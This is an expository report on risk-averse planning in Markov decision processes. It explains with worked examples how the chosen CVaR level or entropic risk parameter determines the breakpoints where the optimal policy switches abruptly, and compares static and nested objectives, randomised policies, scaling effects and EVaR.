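# How the choice of risk level changes what a risk-averse policy does

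## Risk-averse objectives and the number that sets their caution

Risk-averse planning is the study of how to act step by step under uncertainty when bad outcomes should count for more than they do in an average. Most accounts date the field to a 1972 operations research paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson. Today it also covers risk-averse reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) lists autonomous driving, HIV treatment, the timing of liver transplants and the liquidation of investments among the field's applications. In each, a designer replaces the average outcome with a risk measure, a formula that turns a spread of possible outcomes into one score. The common risk measures all contain a number that someone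 must choose to set how cautious the score is.

### Policies and their returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in some state and the agent picks an action. The reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sorts policies by the information they use. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, a Markovian policy may also depend on the time step, and a history-dependent policy may use every state and action so far.

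The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Many authors also multiply each later reward by a power of a discount factor below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Because the next state is random, the return is random too, so each policy has a distribution of returns. The classical objective is to maximize the mean of that distribution. Much of this objective's appeal is that a policy without memory is always good enough for it.

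A rare disaster may barely change the mean, so a policy with the best average outcome can still be too dangerous to use. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, give the example of a surgical planner looking for the shortest path to an organ. A path that runs close to an artery may be the best on average, but no surgeon would accept it. The mean can also fail to reflect people's preferences in milder cases. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, compare a sure payment of 50 with a 5% chance of 1,000. Both are worth 50 on average, yet most people take the sure payment.

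### Three ways to score a spread of returns

Write X for the return of a policy. Value at risk at level α is the return that marks off the worst fraction α of outcomes:

VaR_α[X] = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α.

It is easy to explain and has an obvious weakness: it depends on where the bad tail begins and not on how bad the tail gets. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) repairs this by averaging over the tail:

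CVaR_α[X] = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u[X] du.

CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1, that fraction includes every outcome, so CVaR is the mean return. As α falls towards 0, CVaR falls towards the worst possible return.

Entropic risk works differently. It has no cut-off, and every outcome keeps some weight, which grows exponentially as the return gets worse:

Ent_β[X] = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)], with β > 0.

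As β approaches 0 this score approaches the mean, and as β grows without bound it approaches the worst possible return. For small β, a series expansion gives

Ent_β[X] ≈ mean − (β/2) × variance,

so β is roughly the price that the objective puts on variance. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, note that the formula is exact when the return follows a normal distribution.

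To see how the risk level affects the score, suppose a policy returns −10 with probability 5%, 0 with probability 15%, 10 with probability 50% and 20 with probability 30%. The last column of the table gives the weight of the worst outcome, which is how much the score rises for each unit the −10 improves.

| Score | Value | Weight of the −10 outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 10.5 | 5% |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 5.0 | 10% |
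| CVaR, α = 0.2 | −2.5 | 25% |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | −10.0 | 100% |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 | 10.17 | 6% |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 6.72 | 27% |
| Entropic, β = 1 | −7.00 | over 99.9% |

In the CVaR column, the tail at α = 0.2 consists of the −10 and the 0, so the score is (0.05 × −10 + 0.15 × 0) / 0.2 = −2.5. CVaR multiplies the probability of each outcome inside the tail by 1/α and gives outcomes above the tail zero weight. At α = 0.1, replacing the −10 with −1,000 would leave the value at risk at 0 but lower the CVaR from −5 to −500.

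CVaR at α = 0.2 and entropic risk at β = 0.1 give the worst outcome nearly the same weight, but their scores are more than nine points apart. This is because CVaR gives no weight to the good outcomes, 10 and 20, while the entropic score gives them a combined weight of 44%. So there is no general conversion from α to β. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) also criticizes β as hard to interpret and says it does not relate well to value at risk or CVaR.

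The mean-variance approximation also works only for small β. The variance of the list is 64.75, so the approximation gives 10.18 at β = 0.01, which is very good, and 7.26 at β = 0.1, which is tolerable. At β = 1 it gives −21.9, far below the policy's worst possible return.

CVaR and the entropic score also respond differently to a change of units. Measuring returns in ten-cent pieces instead of euros multiplies them all by ten, and every CVaR grows by the same factor. The entropic score at β = 0.01, however, rises from 10.17 against a mean of 10.5 to 67.2 against a mean of 105, a much heavier discount relative to the mean. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only if the scale of the rewards is known, whereas α = 0.05 refers to the worst twentieth of episodes at any scale.

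### Once per episode or once per step

In a sequence of decisions, static risk applies the risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode, while nested risk applies it at every step, to the current reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows. The two can lead to different actions even when the measure and the risk level are the same.

Suppose an episode has two steps. In the first, a fair coin flip gives the agent a reward of 0 or 6. Both results lead to the same state, where the agent must choose between a certain reward of 4 and a second fair coin flip that gives a reward of 0 or 10. The objective is CVaR at α = 0.5, the average of the worse half of outcomes.

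An agent that always takes the sure 4 ends with 4 or 10, and its static CVaR is 4. An agent that always gambles ends with 0, 6, 10 or 16, each a quarter of the time, and has a static CVaR of 3. The best policy gambles after a 0 and takes the sure 4 after a 6. It ends with 0 a quarter of the time and with 10 otherwise, which gives a static CVaR of 5. No policy that depends only on the current state can match this, because the state is the same after a 0 and after a 6.

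The need for memory comes from an equivalent formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α[X] = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[max(z − X, 0)] }.

For a given target z, the agent minimises its average shortfall below z. In the coin example the right target is 10, and the best choice depends on how much the agent already has. After a 0, the sure payment leaves a shortfall of 6 and the gamble leaves 5 on average, so the gamble is better. After a 6, the sure payment leaves no shortfall and the gamble leaves 2 on average, so the sure payment is better.

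According to *Beyond CVaR* (2025), Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that the policy needs only one extra statistic, not the full history. Adding that statistic to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses a construction of this kind, with a running total of cost as the extra variable. However, this gives the state space a continuous dimension, which Marthe and colleagues consider intractable except in very simple MDPs.

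In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proposed to reduce computation by tracking a running risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1, instead of the running total. They claimed that one computation would then yield the optimal policies for all values of α. The method spread widely before Hau and colleagues found a counterexample. Its decomposition is correct for scoring a fixed policy, but it can fail to find the best policy however finely one divides the risk levels. When this method is used to compare policies across risk levels, an apparent difference between two levels could therefore be an error of the algorithm. Methods that track the accumulated reward are unaffected.

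Entropic risk escapes the problem through a property of the exponential. If the agent has collected y so far and F is what is still to come, then

exp(−β(y + F)) = exp(−βy) × exp(−βF).

Past rewards put the same factor in front of every option, so they cannot change the options' order. In the coin example at β = 0.1, the second coin is worth 3.80, less than the sure 4, whether it follows a 0 or a 6. Without discounting, static and nested entropic risk are the same. Marthe and colleagues cite earlier proofs that entropic risk is the only non-linear measure of the return with such a step-by-step recursion.

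Under static entropic risk, discounting makes the agent less risk-averse as the episode goes on, because shrinking a reward to a quarter of its size has the same effect as judging it with a quarter of the β. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz reproduce an example from 1976 in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two gambles. The first pays 0 or 4 with equal probability. The second pays 1 with probability 90% and 5 otherwise. Each round counts a quarter as much as the one before, and the risk parameter is 1. Under nested risk, the second gamble is best in every round. Under static risk, it is best only in the first round, where it scores 1.10 against 0.68, and the first gamble is better in every later round. The optimal policy under static risk therefore depends on the round number, but still not on past rewards.

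Nested CVaR also avoids the need for memory, but it does so by changing the objective. In the coin example, the planner works backwards. The second coin has a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.5, so the planner takes the sure 4, and the whole episode scores 4. It cannot find the policy worth 5. The score of the agent that always gambles falls from 3 to 0, because nesting takes the worse half at each coin. Chow and colleagues call iterated risk very conservative because it allows for the worst at every step. Nested scores also depend on when the uncertainty resolves. A single draw among 0, 6, 10 and 16 has a CVaR of 3, but the same four returns reached through two coins have a nested CVaR of 0. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) describes such a measure as not law-invariant, meaning that the distribution of the return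 does not determine the score.

Nested CVaR is popular in applications because it is much easier to compute than static CVaR, but it can be a poor substitute. In a test by Marthe and colleagues, a policy planned with a nested measure reached a static CVaR of 30.00 at α = 0.05, worse than the 31.45 reached by the policy that maximised the mean.

### Reading the numbers in other papers

In what follows, X is a return, so higher is better. A smaller α or a larger positive β means more risk aversion. Other papers use different conventions, so a reader who carries a number from one paper to another can easily reverse its meaning.

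Marthe and colleagues write entropic risk as (1/β) ln E[exp(βX)], so negative values of β mean risk aversion, and their β = −0.1 is listed as 0.1 in the table above. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use positive values for risk aversion, but they call the risk parameter γ and use β for the discount factor. *RASR* (2022) uses α for the entropic parameter and β for the tail level, where 0 gives the mean.

Definitions of CVaR differ mainly in whether they use returns or losses. Chow and colleagues define it on costs, so the tail contains the highest costs and the agent minimises the score. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019) also uses costs, but its risk level runs in the opposite direction to α in this report. A level of 0 gives the mean and values near 1 approach the worst case, so 0.95 there is α = 0.05 here. "Average value at risk" and "expected shortfall" are other names for CVaR,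 and *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) uses "dynamic" for what others call nested, recursive or iterated.

### From the score to the behaviour

For a fixed policy, a small change in α or β makes only a small change in the score. The scores in the table are points on two continuous curves that run from 10.5 down towards −10. But when a designer sets the risk level, the planner searches for the policy that scores highest at that level, and the designer sees that policy's behaviour. If nothing in the problem favours α = 0.10 over α = 0.12, does choosing one rather than the other make only a small difference to the behaviour?

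## Why the best policy jumps as the CVaR level changes

A small change in α, such as from 0.10 to 0.12, usually leaves the best policy unchanged. Occasionally it crosses a breakpoint, where another policy becomes best, and the behaviour then changes abruptly and by a large amount.

### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action that gives a reward of 4 and a risky action that gives −20 with probability p and 10 otherwise. The risky action's mean reward is 10 − 30p, so it is better on average when p is below 0.2.

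The safe action has a CVaR of 4 at every level. For the risky action, the worst fraction α of outcomes contains all the −20s once α is at least p, and 10s make up the rest of it. So

CVaR_α = [p × (−20) + (α − p) × 10] / α = 10 − 30p/α, for α ≥ p.

When α is below p, the tail holds nothing but −20s and the CVaR is −20. Setting 10 − 30p/α equal to 4 gives α = 5p. Above that level the risky action is best, and below it the safe one is. With p = 0.1 the breakpoint is at 0.5:

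| α | CVaR of safe action | CVaR of risky action | Best action | Mean of best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | −20 | Safe | 4 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 0 | Safe | 4 |
| 0.49 | 4 | 3.88 | Safe | 4 |
| 0.51 | 4 | 4.12 | Risky | 7 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 6.25 | Risky | 7 |
| 1.00 | 4 | 7 | Risky | 7 |

Between α = 0.49 and α = 0.51 the best score barely moves, from 4 to 4.12. The mean of the chosen action goes from 4 to 7, and the chance of losing 20 goes from nothing to one in ten. (Entropic risk also switches between these two actions, at a value of β that depends on the payoffs in a different way.)

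Few people would set α near 0.5, but the breakpoint depends on p. With p = 0.01 it is at α = 0.05, a conventional choice. At that level, a very small difference in the estimated risk can change the decision. If the planner estimates p = 0.009, the risky action has a CVaR of 4.6, so the planner takes it and earns about 9.7 on average. If it estimates p = 0.011, the CVaR is 3.4, so it takes the safe 4. A modest number of episodes is not enough to distinguish between these two estimates.

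The formula depends on p and α only through their ratio, p/α, so near a breakpoint a 10% error in the disaster's probability matters about as much as a 10% change in the risk level. Risk levels of 0.10 and 0.12 can also give different best policies. For example, when p = 0.022, the breakpoint is 0.11.

The payoffs matter as well. If the safe action pays s, and the risky action pays b in the bad case and g in the good case, the breakpoint is

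α* = p × (g − b) / (g − s).

Either changing the disaster from −20 to −50 or raising the safe payment from 4 to 7 moves the breakpoint from 5p to 10p. People who design reward functions often choose the penalty for a crash or failure only roughly, and that penalty helps determine the risk level at which the behaviour changes.

### What a switch costs

The two actions have the same CVaR at the breakpoint, so switching between them there does not change the planner's objective value. Close to the breakpoint, choosing the wrong action lowers the CVaR only slightly. For example, with p = 0.1 and α = 0.49, the risky action has a CVaR of 3.88, while the other action has a CVaR of 4.

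The mean is another matter. Substituting the breakpoint formula into the mean of the risky action gives

mean of risky action − mean of safe action = (1 − α*) × (g − s).

With the breakpoint at 0.5, switching to the safe option lowers the average return by 3 points, half of the 6-point gap between the good outcome and the safe payment. With the breakpoint at 0.05, it lowers the average return by 5.7 points, or 95% of the gap. So in this example, switching at a low level gives up more average return than switching at a high one.

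The same reasoning applies to any two policies. If their CVaRs are equal at α*, the worst α* fraction of their outcomes has the same average under both, so any difference between their means must come from the remaining outcomes, which CVaR at α* ignores. That difference can be arbitrarily large, because raising the remaining outcomes of one policy doesn't change its CVaR at α*.

A planner that maximises the mean also switches actions abruptly, when p passes 0.2. Both actions have a mean of 4 at that point, so a designer who cares only about the mean has no reason to prefer either. A designer who uses CVaR and also cares about the average has a reason to care which action the planner takes, because two actions with the same CVaR can have different means.

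### When two policies change places

The general rule is easiest to see after multiplying CVaR by α, which gives the integral of the value at risk from 0 to α, here called the tail integral. It starts at 0, adds up the outcomes from the worst upwards, and equals the mean at α = 1. Its slope at α is the value at risk, the outcome at the edge of the tail. For the safe action, the tail integral is the straight line 4α. For the risky action with p = 0.1, it falls with a slope of −20 to −2 at α = 0.1, then rises with a slope of 10, following 10α − 3. The two lines meet at α = 0.5, where both equal 2.

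At a given α, the policy with the highest tail integral also has the highest CVaR, so two policies can swap ranks only where their tail integrals cross. Just above a crossing, the policy with the higher value at risk at that level has the higher CVaR, because its tail integral has the greater slope.

At each α, the best attainable tail integral is the highest of these curves. The maximum of finitely many continuous curves is continuous, so the best score never jumps and only has a kink where one curve replaces another. The best policy does jump there, because the planner has no option between the safe action and the risky one. A finite MDP with a fixed number of steps has finitely many deterministic policies, and each policy's tail integral consists of finitely many straight pieces. The range of α therefore splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own best policy (or several tied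 ones).

A jump can be small. In a problem with thousands of states, two successive optimal policies may differ only in the action for one state that the agent rarely visits.

Some pairs of policies keep the same order at every α. A return X dominates a return Y in second-order stochastic dominance if the tail integral of X is at least as high as that of Y at every α from 0 to 1, and higher at some α. Equivalently, everyone who maximises the mean of some increasing concave utility function, and so prefers more to less and dislikes risk, ranks X at least as high as Y. A policy that dominates all others is optimal at every α. In the example, the safe action dominates when p is 0.2 or more, because it then has both a better worst case and at least as high a mean.

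When p is below 0.2, neither action dominates, because the safe action has the better worst outcome and the risky one has the better mean. This pattern always produces at least one breakpoint, because the policy with the better worst outcome is better near α = 0, the policy with the better mean is better at α = 1, and their CVaR curves must cross in between.

The CVaR curves of two policies can also cross more than once. Suppose policy A returns 1, 1, 1 or 10 and policy B returns 0, 4, 4 or 4, each with probability a quarter.

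| α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2.67 |
| 1.00 | 3.25 | 3 |

A is best below α = 1/3, B is best from there to about 0.958, and A is best again above that. A therefore has the highest mean and is also the policy a very cautious designer would get. Someone who tested only α = 0.25 and α = 1 would find A best at both levels and might conclude that the level does not matter, although B is best over more than 60% of the range.

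### Randomising does not smooth the jump

Randomising makes things worse under CVaR, so the agent can't improve on an abrupt switch by gradually raising the probability of the risky action as α rises. Take p = 0.1 and α = 0.5, where both actions score exactly 4. If the agent chooses between them with a fair coin, it receives −20 with probability 5%, 4 with probability 50% and 10 with probability 45%. The worst half contains all the −20s and most of the 4s, so the CVaR is (0.05 × −20 + 0.45 × 4) / 0.5 = 1.6.

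Choosing between two policies at random never gives a higher CVaR than the better policy alone. The target formula defines CVaR as the highest value of z − (1/α) E[max(z − X, 0)] over all targets z. For a fixed target, this expression is linear in the distribution of X, so a coin toss between two policies gives the average of their two values. But each policy reaches its CVaR at its own best target, and the mixture has to use one target for both. The CVaR of a mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of the CVaRs of its parts. In the example, the best target is 4 for the safe action and 10 for the risky one, and each action alone has a CVaR of 4. At a target of 4, the safe action has a value of 4 and the risky one −0.8, which average to 1.6. At a target of 10, the values are −2 and 4, which average to 1.

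Hau and colleagues rely on this property, which they take from earlier work, when they restrict their search to deterministic policies. Xia and Glynn (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion*, prove a version of it for systems that run indefinitely. Their CVaR applies to the cost of a single period once the system has settled down, not to the return of an episode, but the argument is similar. For any fixed target, including the best one, the problem is an ordinary average-cost MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy.

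The penalty on mixtures can keep an algorithm that improves a policy by small steps from finding the better action. At α = 0.6, with p still 0.1, the risky action scores 5 and the safe one 4. An agent that takes the risky action with probability q scores 4 − 4q when q is below 4/9, and 5q above it. As q rises from 0, the score falls from 4 to about 2.2 before climbing to 5, so an algorithm that starts from the safe action and looks only at small changes would stay there.

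Xia and Glynn found such local optima in a small investment problem. An investor divides $10,000 between a riskless and a risky asset while the market moves among ten conditions. At a level equivalent to α = 0.34, their algorithm stopped at one of two policies, depending on where it started. In the worst 34% of periods, one policy cost $4.43 on average and the other $12.58. Neither improves if the investor follows another policy with a small probability. Two runs at the same risk level can therefore end in different policies even when no breakpoint is near.

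In the basic example, the best policy still jumps if the agent can divide its stake between the two actions instead of tossing a coin to choose one. If it puts a share w on the risky action and the rest on the safe one, its CVaR is w times the risky CVaR plus (1 − w) times 4. This is linear in w, so the best share is 0 or 1 except at the breakpoint, where all shares tie. The best share changes gradually only in problems with more structure, such as two assets with normally distributed returns that partly offset each other.

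### Constraints make randomising useful

The case against randomising holds only while CVaR is the whole objective. Suppose instead that the designer maximises the mean and limits the chance of a −20 to 5%. The risky action, with p = 0.1, breaks this limit, and the safe action has a mean of 4. Choosing between them with a fair coin meets the limit exactly and has a mean of 5.5. As the designer relaxes the limit from 0 to 10%, the best probability of taking the risky action rises steadily from 0 to 1, and the mean rises from 4 to 7 without a jump. The change is gradual because the mean and the chance of a −20 are both linear in the distribution, so a mixture's value for each is the weighted average of the two actions' values.

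When the limit is on CVaR itself, randomising removes only part of the jump. Suppose the designer maximises the mean subject to a CVaR of at least 0. Without randomising, the agent can first choose the risky action at α = 0.3, where the mean jumps from 4 to 7. With randomising, it can choose the risky action a third of the time at α = 0.2, which gives a CVaR of exactly 0 and a mean of 5. Just below α = 0.3 it can do so half the time, for a mean of 5.5. At 0.3 the probability jumps from a half to 1 and the mean from 5.5 to 7. This remaining jump comes from the same dip in the middle, because at α = 0.3 the pure risky action meets the limit but a policy that takes it 90% of the time does not.

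Another objection to randomised policies, unrelated to scores, is that the 5% limit holds only over many episodes. In an episode where the coin picks the risky action, the chance of a −20 is still 10%, and a patient or passenger may not care that the coin could have picked the other action.

### Two breakpoints in a sequential problem

The counterexample that Hau and colleagues built against the method of Chow and colleagues is also a simple example of breakpoints. An episode leads with equal probability to one of two states. In one, the agent has no choice and receives 200. In the other, the decision state, it chooses among three actions: a sure 0, a moderate gamble that pays −100 or 400 with equal probability, and a large gamble. The published scores and breakpoints imply that the large gamble pays −600 with probability 25% and 600 otherwise.

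Godbout and Durand computed the CVaR of all three policies across the whole range of α and found breakpoints at 0.375 and 0.6875.

| Action in the decision state | Returns of the episode | Mean | CVaR at 0.25 | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.75 | Optimal when α is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0 | 0 (50%), 200 (50%) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 | below 0.375 |
| Moderate gamble | −100 (25%), 200 (50%), 400 (25%) | 175 | −100 | 50 | 100 | 0.375 to 0.6875 |
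| Large gamble | −600 (12.5%), 200 (50%), 600 (37.5%) | 250 | −200 | 0 | 133.3 | above 0.6875 |

We can check both numbers with the tail integrals. For α between 0.25 and 0.5, the integral is 200α − 75 for the moderate gamble and 0 for the sure action, so they cross at 0.375. For α between 0.625 and 0.75, the integral is 600α − 350 for the large gamble and 200α − 75 for the moderate one, so they cross at 0.6875. Each switch changes the mean by 75. The switch at 0.6875 also changes the worst possible return from −100 to −600, although both policies have a CVaR of 90.9 there.

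An action can be optimal for the whole episode even if it would not be optimal at any level were the state in which the agent takes it the whole problem. The moderate gamble is an example. In the decision state alone, the sure 0 would be best for α below 0.5 and the large gamble for α above 0.5. The moderate gamble becomes the best choice only because half of all episodes end with 200 somewhere else. At α = 0.5, the right target for the whole episode is 200. In the decision state, the average shortfall below 200 is 150 for the moderate gamble and 200 for each of the other actions.

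A planner that tracks a running risk level fails because of these jumps. It relies on the fact that CVaR equals the mean under the worst reweighting of the probabilities that multiplies none of them by more than 1/α. The running level of a state is α times the factor that this reweighting applies to the state, which is the share of episodes through that state that belong to the overall tail.

Take α = 0.5 and write y for the running level in the decision state. The other state then has a running level of 1 − y. The method works out the best action in the decision state for each y separately, which gives

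score = max(0, 600y − 300) + 200 × (1 − y),

and then looks for the worst y. The minimum is 100, at y = 0.5. No policy achieves this score. The formula lets the agent take the sure 0 when y is low and the large gamble when y is high, as if it could see how the tail falls between the two states before acting. A real agent has to commit itself. If it commits to the sure 0, the worst y is 1 and the score is 0. If it commits to the large gamble, the worst y is 0.25 and the score is again 0. The moderate gamble guarantees 50, but the method never selects it.

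According to Hau and colleagues, the method chooses the worst of the three actions for starting levels between 0.25 and 0.625. At α = 0.3, for instance, the large gamble has a CVaR of −133, while the sure action has a CVaR of 0. They also show that larger payoffs in the large gamble can make the loss arbitrarily big. A sweep that used this method would miss the middle policy and find one breakpoint instead of two.

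### No single policy for every starting level

Godbout and Durand prove that, in this same problem, no single deterministic policy that chooses its action from the current state and the running level is optimal for every starting α. A better algorithm therefore could not find such a policy.

The proof compares three starting levels. In each case one can count how much of the overall tail passes through the decision state under the optimal policy:

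- At α = 0.25 the agent should take the sure 0. The worst quarter of episodes consists entirely of 0s, and all of them pass through the decision state.
- At α = 0.5 it should take the moderate gamble. The worst half consists of the −100s, which are a quarter of all episodes, and an equal number of 200s from the other state.
- At α = 0.75 it should take the large gamble. The tail contains the −600s, all the 200s and enough 600s to fill the remaining eighth. The −600s and 600s together again make up a quarter of all episodes.

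Half of all episodes pass through the decision state, so a quarter of all episodes is half of the episodes that reach it. The running level there is 0.5 in all three cases. A policy that depends only on the state and the running level has the same inputs each time, yet it would have to take three different actions. Godbout and Durand find such conflicts over a wide range of starting levels, not only these three.

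The result applies only to deterministic policies indexed in one particular way, and it leaves open whether a policy tied to a single starting level can use the running level correctly. Godbout and Durand give an example that does at α = 0.5. This policy takes the moderate gamble when the running level is at least 0.5 and the sure 0 otherwise, and its computed score of 50 is its true CVaR. They advise practitioners to train a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

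They also describe the older approach, which tracks accumulated reward, as limited to one starting level at a time. That limit seems too strict. For a given target, minimising the average shortfall does not involve α, so one table of best actions by target can serve every level, although the range of possible targets may mean the table takes a lot of computation. In the decision state, the table gives the sure 0 for targets below 100, the moderate gamble for targets between 100 and 400, and the large gamble for targets above 400. The starting level only determines which target to use, and that target also jumps, from 0 to 200 at α = 0.375 and from 200 to 600 at α = 0.6875.

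## How the best policy changes with the entropic risk parameter

The best policy also changes in jumps under entropic risk, but the breakpoints depend on different features of the problem than they do under CVaR. In tasks without a fixed length, the objective can be infinite when β is above a certain value.

### The same two actions

Take again the safe action that pays 4 and the risky action that pays −20 with probability p and 10 otherwise. The risky action has the higher entropic score when its average of exp(−βX) is below exp(−4β). After dividing by exp(−4β), the condition is

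p × exp(24β) + (1 − p) × exp(−6β) < 1.

The 24 is the distance from the safe payment down to the disaster, and the 6 is the distance up to the good outcome. The safe action scores 4 at every β, and the risky action scores as follows:

| β | Risky action, p = 0.1 | Risky action, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain mean) | 7.00 | 9.70 |
| 0.01 | 6.56 | 9.65 |
| 0.05 | 4.03 | 9.32 |
| 0.10 | −0.68 | 8.25 |
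| 0.17 | −6.77 | 4.31 |
| 0.18 | −7.43 | 3.53 |

The breakpoint is at β ≈ 0.050 for p = 0.1 and at β ≈ 0.174 for p = 0.01. Making the disaster ten times rarer raises this breakpoint about 3.5-fold, whereas it lowers the CVaR breakpoint tenfold, from 0.5 to 0.05. For rare disasters, the breakpoint is roughly ln(1/p)/24.

Uncertainty about the probability of the disaster therefore matters less when choosing β than when choosing α. Estimates of 0.009 and 0.011 led to opposite decisions under CVaR at α = 0.05, but they shift the entropic breakpoint only from 0.179 to 0.169.

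The size of the disaster affects the entropic breakpoint more than the CVaR breakpoint. If the bad outcome is −50 instead of −20 and p is 0.01, the CVaR breakpoint doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, while the entropic breakpoint falls from 0.174 to 0.065, a factor of 2.7. Entropic risk puts the size of a loss inside an exponential and the probability outside it. A designer who knows how often crashes happen but has only guessed at the penalty has more reason to worry about β than about α.

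The mean-variance approximation predicts the switch poorly. It puts the breakpoint at twice the difference in means divided by the variance, which is 0.074 for p = 0.1 and 1.28 for p = 0.01, and the second figure is more than seven times the true value. A gamble with a rare disaster has a small variance, but the entropic score penalises it mostly for its long lower tail.

Randomising is harmless here, unlike under CVaR. The average of exp(−βX) for a mixture of two actions is the weighted average of their two values, so the mixture's score always lies between the two actions' scores. At the breakpoint every mixture scores 4. The score has no dip between the two actions that could trap an algorithm that raises the probability of the better one in small steps. Mixing does not help either, so the best action still switches all at once, with the same drop in the mean as under CVaR.

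### Changing the units moves every breakpoint

Multiplying all rewards by 100 moves the breakpoint at β = 0.050 to 0.00050. Every breakpoint in a problem shifts by the same factor, because only the product of β and the reward enters the exponential. If the rewards change from euros to cents and β stays at 0.01, β goes from a fifth of the breakpoint to 20 times the breakpoint.

Marthe and colleagues acknowledge this problem but note that MDPs typically use normalised rewards, which mitigates it. Their own theorems assume rewards between −1 and 1. But normalising makes β comparable only between problems with a similar worst case. If a designer divides all rewards by the largest one in absolute size, here 20, then β = 1 on the new scale is the same as β = 0.05 on the original scale. If someone later adds a penalty of −200 for an event that almost never happens, normalising divides all rewards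 by 200, and β = 1 now corresponds to β = 0.005 on the original scale. The agent becomes ten times less risk-averse in every ordinary decision because of an outcome it may never encounter.

Another way to remove the dependence on units is to let a tail level choose β. The entropic value at risk (EVaR) at level α is

EVaR_α[X] = the highest value over β > 0 of { Ent_β[X] + ln(α)/β }.

If the rewards grow 100-fold, the β that attains the maximum in EVaR's definition shrinks 100-fold, and EVaR ranks the policies in the same order. EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same α. Marthe and colleagues cite a result by Hau and colleagues that the best policy under EVaR is also optimal under entropic risk for some β, so a planner can find it by searching the policies that are optimal under entropic risk.

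The same α can make a planner far more cautious under EVaR than under CVaR, though. Under EVaR, the risky action beats the safe one only if α exceeds the minimum, over all β, of the left side of the condition above. This puts the breakpoint at 0.957 for p = 0.1 and at 0.651 for p = 0.01, compared with 0.5 and 0.05 under CVaR. At α = 0.05, an EVaR planner rejects the risky action unless the chance of losing 20 is below about 1 in 39 million.

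### Why there are finitely many optimal policies

Marthe and colleagues study MDPs with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps. They prove that the optimality front, the list of all policies that are best at some β, is finite, and that each policy on it is optimal for β in a finite union of closed intervals.

Each policy has finitely many possible returns, so its average of exp(−βX) is a finite sum of exponentials in β. Two policies tie at the values of β where their sums are equal. The difference between the sums is analytic (a power series describes it around every point), so unless it is zero everywhere, it has only finitely many zeros in a bounded interval. Marthe and colleagues argue separately that the best action stops changing once β is large enough. Since there are finitely many policies, there are finitely many pairs to compare and therefore finitely many breakpoints.

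Counting zeros also bounds the number of breakpoints. A sum of n exponentials with different exponents has at most n − 1 real zeros. The condition for the safe and risky actions involves three exponentials, counting the constant 1 as an exponential with exponent zero, so it has at most two zeros. One is always at β = 0, where both sides equal 1 because probabilities add up to 1, so there is at most one breakpoint.

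When there are more possible returns, the best policy can change more times as β increases. Policy A from the previous section returns 1, 1, 1 or 10 with equal probability, and policy B returns 0, 4, 4 or 4. Together they have four different returns, so there can be three zeros, including the one at β = 0. The other two are at β ≈ 0.045 and β ≈ 1.06. B is best between these two levels. A is best below them because it has the higher mean, and above them because its worst outcome is better. A policy's set of optimal levels can therefore have a gap under entropic risk as well.

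Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024), in *Blackwell Optimality and Policy Stability for Long-Run Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control*, obtain a similar structure for systems that run forever. Their objective is the limit, as n grows, of the entropic score of the first n rewards divided by n. For a fixed policy, this long-run score depends on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix whose entries are the transition probabilities, each multiplied by the exponential of the reward. They show that the score is analytic in the risk parameter if the system mixes well enough that its starting state stops mattering. The set of risk levels at which a given policy is optimal is then a countable union of closed intervals. If a policy is the only optimal one at some level, it is also optimal on an interval around that level.

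One of their examples has four states that pay 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each of two actions draws the next state from a fixed distribution:

| Action | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Chance of 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Action 1 is best for β up to 0.962, and action 2 is best above that. Bäuerle and colleagues also consider negative β, which makes the objective risk-seeking, and find that action 2 is best again below −0.962. Action 2 has the lower chance of the worst state and the higher chance of the best one, so it is the best choice under both strong risk aversion and strong risk seeking.

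### Finding the breakpoints one state at a time

Under entropic risk, the best action in a state does not depend on past rewards or on outcomes in branches of the problem that the agent did not enter. In the counterexample of Hau and colleagues, the agent chooses among a sure 0, a moderate gamble and a large gamble. The moderate gamble was optimal at some CVaR levels only because half of all episodes never reach this choice and return 200. Under entropic risk, those episodes add the same amount to every policy's average of exp(−βX), so they do not affect which policy is best. The large gamble is best for β below about 0.0012, the moderate one from there to about 0.0066, and the sure 0 above that. These thresholds would be the same if every episode reached the decision state.

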